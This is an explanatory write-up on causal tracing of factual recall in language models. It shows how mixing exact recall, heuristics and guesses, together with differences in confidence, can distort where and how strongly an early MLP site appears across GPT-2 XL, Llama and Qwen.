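The filters also miss some heuristics. They failed to flag 1,771 confident answers that GPT-2 XL gave about invented subjects, although it can't have recalled facts about them. For example, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of these answers were about capital cities, for which there is no name filter. Some of the exact-recall prompts probably contain similar cues, but their subjects must be well known, which makes recall more likely.

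### Only exact recall clearly shows the early site

The experimenters traced the 1,000 prompts of each type with the highest predicted probabilities. They restored MLP states, normalised the effects, and tracked the token that the model predicted, even when it was wrong.

For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, the effect peaked clearly at the last subject token in the middle layers. For generic text, MLP states at that token were not critical. For heuristics, no position was decisive, although the last subject token mattered more than for generic text. For both guesswork and generic text, late-layer states at the last token of the prompt were decisive. This late peak was much smaller for exact recall.

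The results for both Llama 2 models support the same conclusions. Saynova and colleagues plot the effects without giving peak heights or layer numbers, so these traces can't show whether the site is at the same relative depth in Llama 2 as in GPT-2 XL. Their discussion of the traces also covers only MLP states, so it doesn't show whether MLP modules matter more than attention at the last subject token.

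Averaging over different types of prompt can hide these differences. When the experimenters combined 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses, the average again showed the early MLP site, even though about two thirds of the prompts did not clearly show it on their own.

This can happen because a strong effect in a minority of prompts still produces a peak in the average. If restoration at the early site recovers 40% of the lost probability for exact recall and 5% for each of the other two types, the average over equal numbers of each type is about 17%. A reader who saw only that average might conclude that the model recalls all the facts in the same way, but less strongly.

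The prompt types also differ in how familiar their subjects are. The exact-recall prompts have famous subjects, the guesses have obscure ones, and the heuristic prompts have names that the model has probably never seen. An unfamiliar name might produce a different trace just because the model recognises less of it, regardless of where the answer comes from.

A model also usually gives a recalled answer a higher probability than a guess. But low confidence alone probably doesn't explain why guesses lack the early site, because Park and Jo found strong peaks there in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 even for correct answers with a probability of 10% to 20%.

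Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's type from its trace. It was right for about 73% of the test prompts in GPT-2 XL, 78% in Llama 2 7B and 74% in Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% by chance. In GPT-2 XL, it mistook 52 of 250 exact-recall prompts for heuristics. The types therefore do differ on average, but a single trace isn't a reliable test of whether the model recalled the fact. The accuracies may be too high if paraphrases of the same fact appeared in both the training and test sets.

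### What the absence from generic text means

The early site does not appear in generic text, which Saynova and colleagues take as further support for the idea that middle-layer MLP modules store facts. Generic text is a useful control because a site that appeared whenever a model predicted any word would have no special connection with recall.

This control does less to rule out another explanation, that the early site reflects the model recognizing the subject rather than recalling a fact about it. The model hardly needs to know who or what Nara is to predict "the" after "Nara also enjoyed success in". Adding noise to the name therefore removes little that restoration could bring back, wherever the model stores its facts.

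A better control would use prompts that contain the answer but still require the model to identify the subject. Monea and colleagues came closer to this by comparing answers taken from a paragraph with answers that contradicted it. They found that MLP outputs at the last subject token mattered more when the model didn't follow the paragraph.

### Blocking attention gives similar contrasts

The experimenters also repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout in GPT-2 XL, blocking the last token from attending to earlier tokens. The table gives the approximate largest drop in the predicted token's probability.

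| Type | Links to the subject blocked | Links to other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | no drop | 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues had found a drop of up to 60% for the subject in the unsorted set of known facts. The higher figure for exact recall suggests their average included some answers that depended less on the subject.

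Part of the 80% drop could come from blocking the attention sink at the start of the prompt, because the subject includes that position. But the generic sentences also begin with their subjects, and blocking those links lowered the probability by only 7%. So the sink probably doesn't explain most of the contrast, unless common words such as "the" are unusually easy to predict without it.

For heuristics, the lack of a drop reflects two opposite effects. Blocking the subject made an answer more likely when it depended on the prompt's wording, but slightly less likely when it depended on the sound of a person's name. As expected, the last token of the prompt also mattered more in the traces, relative to the last subject token, when the wording was the cue.

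In a further test, the experimenters converted module outputs at the last token into words and found that heuristic answers seemed to come from the late MLP modules there. Tracing could easily miss this when the heuristic relies on the prompt's wording, because adding noise to the name then changes little in those modules.

Saynova and colleagues suggest that late MLP modules at the last token also raise the probability of guesses, using information from both the subject and the relation. This would fit the tracing results, but guessing may involve more than one process. Yu and colleagues found that lower MLP modules and upper attention modules don't always fail together when a model gives a wrong answer. A model could therefore guess because it lacks information about the subject or because it fails to select the right information.

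### The known facts are a mixture

Saynova and colleagues applied their tests to the 1,209 known facts that many tracing studies use. They classed 478 as probable exact recall and 510 as probable heuristics. Another group of 365 facts (30%) was about little-known subjects that GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorised facts about. The last two groups overlap.

GPT-2 XL may have recalled some of the 510 facts, because a filter shows only that a cue was available, not that the model relied on it. For example, a fact about a famous French person with a French name would fail the name test even if the model had memorized the person's nationality. The 478 may also include some guesses, because the set has only one prompt per fact, so the experimenters couldn't check whether the answer stayed the same across paraphrases.

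Some prompts give away the answer. One ends with "the sport of ice", which makes "hockey" easy to predict whoever the athlete is. Of the 22 facts for which noise on the subject made the recorded answer more likely, 18 showed signs of prompt bias. For another 37 facts, noise lowered the answer's probability by less than 40% of its original value. Across all the facts, noise tended to lower the answer's probability less when the prompt was biased (a rank correlation of −0.41).

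Eight prompts are worse because they contain the word "not". In one, the language of Louis Bonaparte "is not the language of the", and the dataset's expected answer, "French", makes the sentence false. These errors arose because Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each template until it named the object. Researchers who trace another model with the known-facts set use these continuations too, so they test Llama or Qwen with wording that suited GPT-2 XL.

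The mixture doesn't undermine the original finding for GPT-2 XL, since the early site is clearest when exact recall is most likely. But it makes the size of the average effect harder to interpret. A weak peak could mean that the model's recall is less concentrated or that fewer of its correct answers come from recall.

### How selection can distort comparisons between models

Each model answers a different set of facts correctly, so filtering for correct answers can change the share of prompts that involve recall as well as the number of prompts. Suppose two models recall facts in the same way, and restoration recovers 40% of the loss for recalled facts and 5% for all others. If recall produces 70% of the first model's correct answers and 30% of the second's, the average recovery is 29.5% for the first model and 15.5% for the second. The early site then looks about half as strong in the second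 model, although the mechanism is the same.

The PRISM counts suggest that such differences can be large. The experimenters checked all three models for exact recall of the same collection of facts, and about three times as many facts met their criteria in either Llama model as in GPT-2 XL. Differences in how the models split answers into tokens may have affected these counts. For the Llama models, the experimenters accepted a first token such as "Constantin" for "Constantinople" if it had more than three characters.

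The choice of facts might explain why Fierro and colleagues found no early MLP site in XGLM. They kept the facts that XGLM completed correctly but didn't separate recall from heuristics and guesses. If most of XGLM's correct answers came from cues in the prompt, that could produce the trace they found, with no early site but strong MLP effects at the end of the prompt. Sorting XGLM's facts with PRISM before tracing them would test this.

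### Confidence changes the height of the peak

Park and Jo give the clearest figures on how confidence affects the early site, though they didn't sort facts by the source of the answer. When they split each model's facts into thirds by confidence, the peak stayed in the same place but its normalised height changed:

| Model | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third | Probabilities separating the thirds |
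|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% | 0.60 and 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% | 0.35 and 0.59 |

In both models, the effect is strongest in the highest-confidence third and weakest in the middle third. Park and Jo's summary that confidence sharpens localisation therefore describes the difference between the lowest and highest thirds better than it describes the middle third.

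The thirds also cover different ranges of probability in each model. Almost all of Qwen's highest third would fall in Llama's lowest or middle third, so comparing the two "highest" rows would confuse a difference in confidence with a difference in recall.

Park and Jo matched facts by confidence, using ten-point probability bands. Qwen's peak was higher than Llama's in seven of the nine bands, all except the two between 40% and 60%.

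The different mixtures of facts affect the average of these peaks. Weighting each band by the number of facts the model has in it gives an average peak of about 74% for Llama and 75% for Qwen, while weighting all bands equally gives about 69% for Llama and 77% for Qwen. Weighting by facts narrows the gap because 283 of Llama's 835 facts have a probability of at least 90%, where its peak is highest, compared with 36 of Qwen's 676.

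This shows that two models can look almost equal in an overall average and differ by eight percentage points once each confidence band carries equal weight. It doesn't establish that Qwen has a stronger early site, because some bands contain few facts (one has only 32 for Llama) and the facts within each band differ between the models.

Matching confidence doesn't ensure that the answers come from recall. A model can assign a high probability to "hockey" after "ice" without having any information about the athlete. Sorting by type doesn't remove the effect of confidence, either. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability prompts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the last token of the prompt had larger effects than in their main traces.

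### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would start with facts that all the models answer correctly, with the same wording and mix of relations for each model. The experimenter would then apply the PRISM tests to each model separately, because one model may recall an answer that another guesses from the name. The main comparison would include only facts that count as exact recall in every model.

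The clean probabilities should also be similar. Two models will rarely give the same fact the same probability, so the experimenter could compare the models within narrow probability bands and give each band the same weight for both models. Averaging the results across each fact's paraphrases first would prevent a fact with ten accepted prompts from counting ten times as much as a fact with one.

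Facts that several models recall confidently are likely to be about famous subjects, and there may be few of them if one of the models is weak. GPT-2 XL has only 191 exact-recall facts in PRISM, so a comparison with Llama 2 could use at most that many. An experimenter could also trace the larger set of facts that each model recalls on its own. If two models differed on their own sets but not on the shared one, the choice of facts would be a likely cause.
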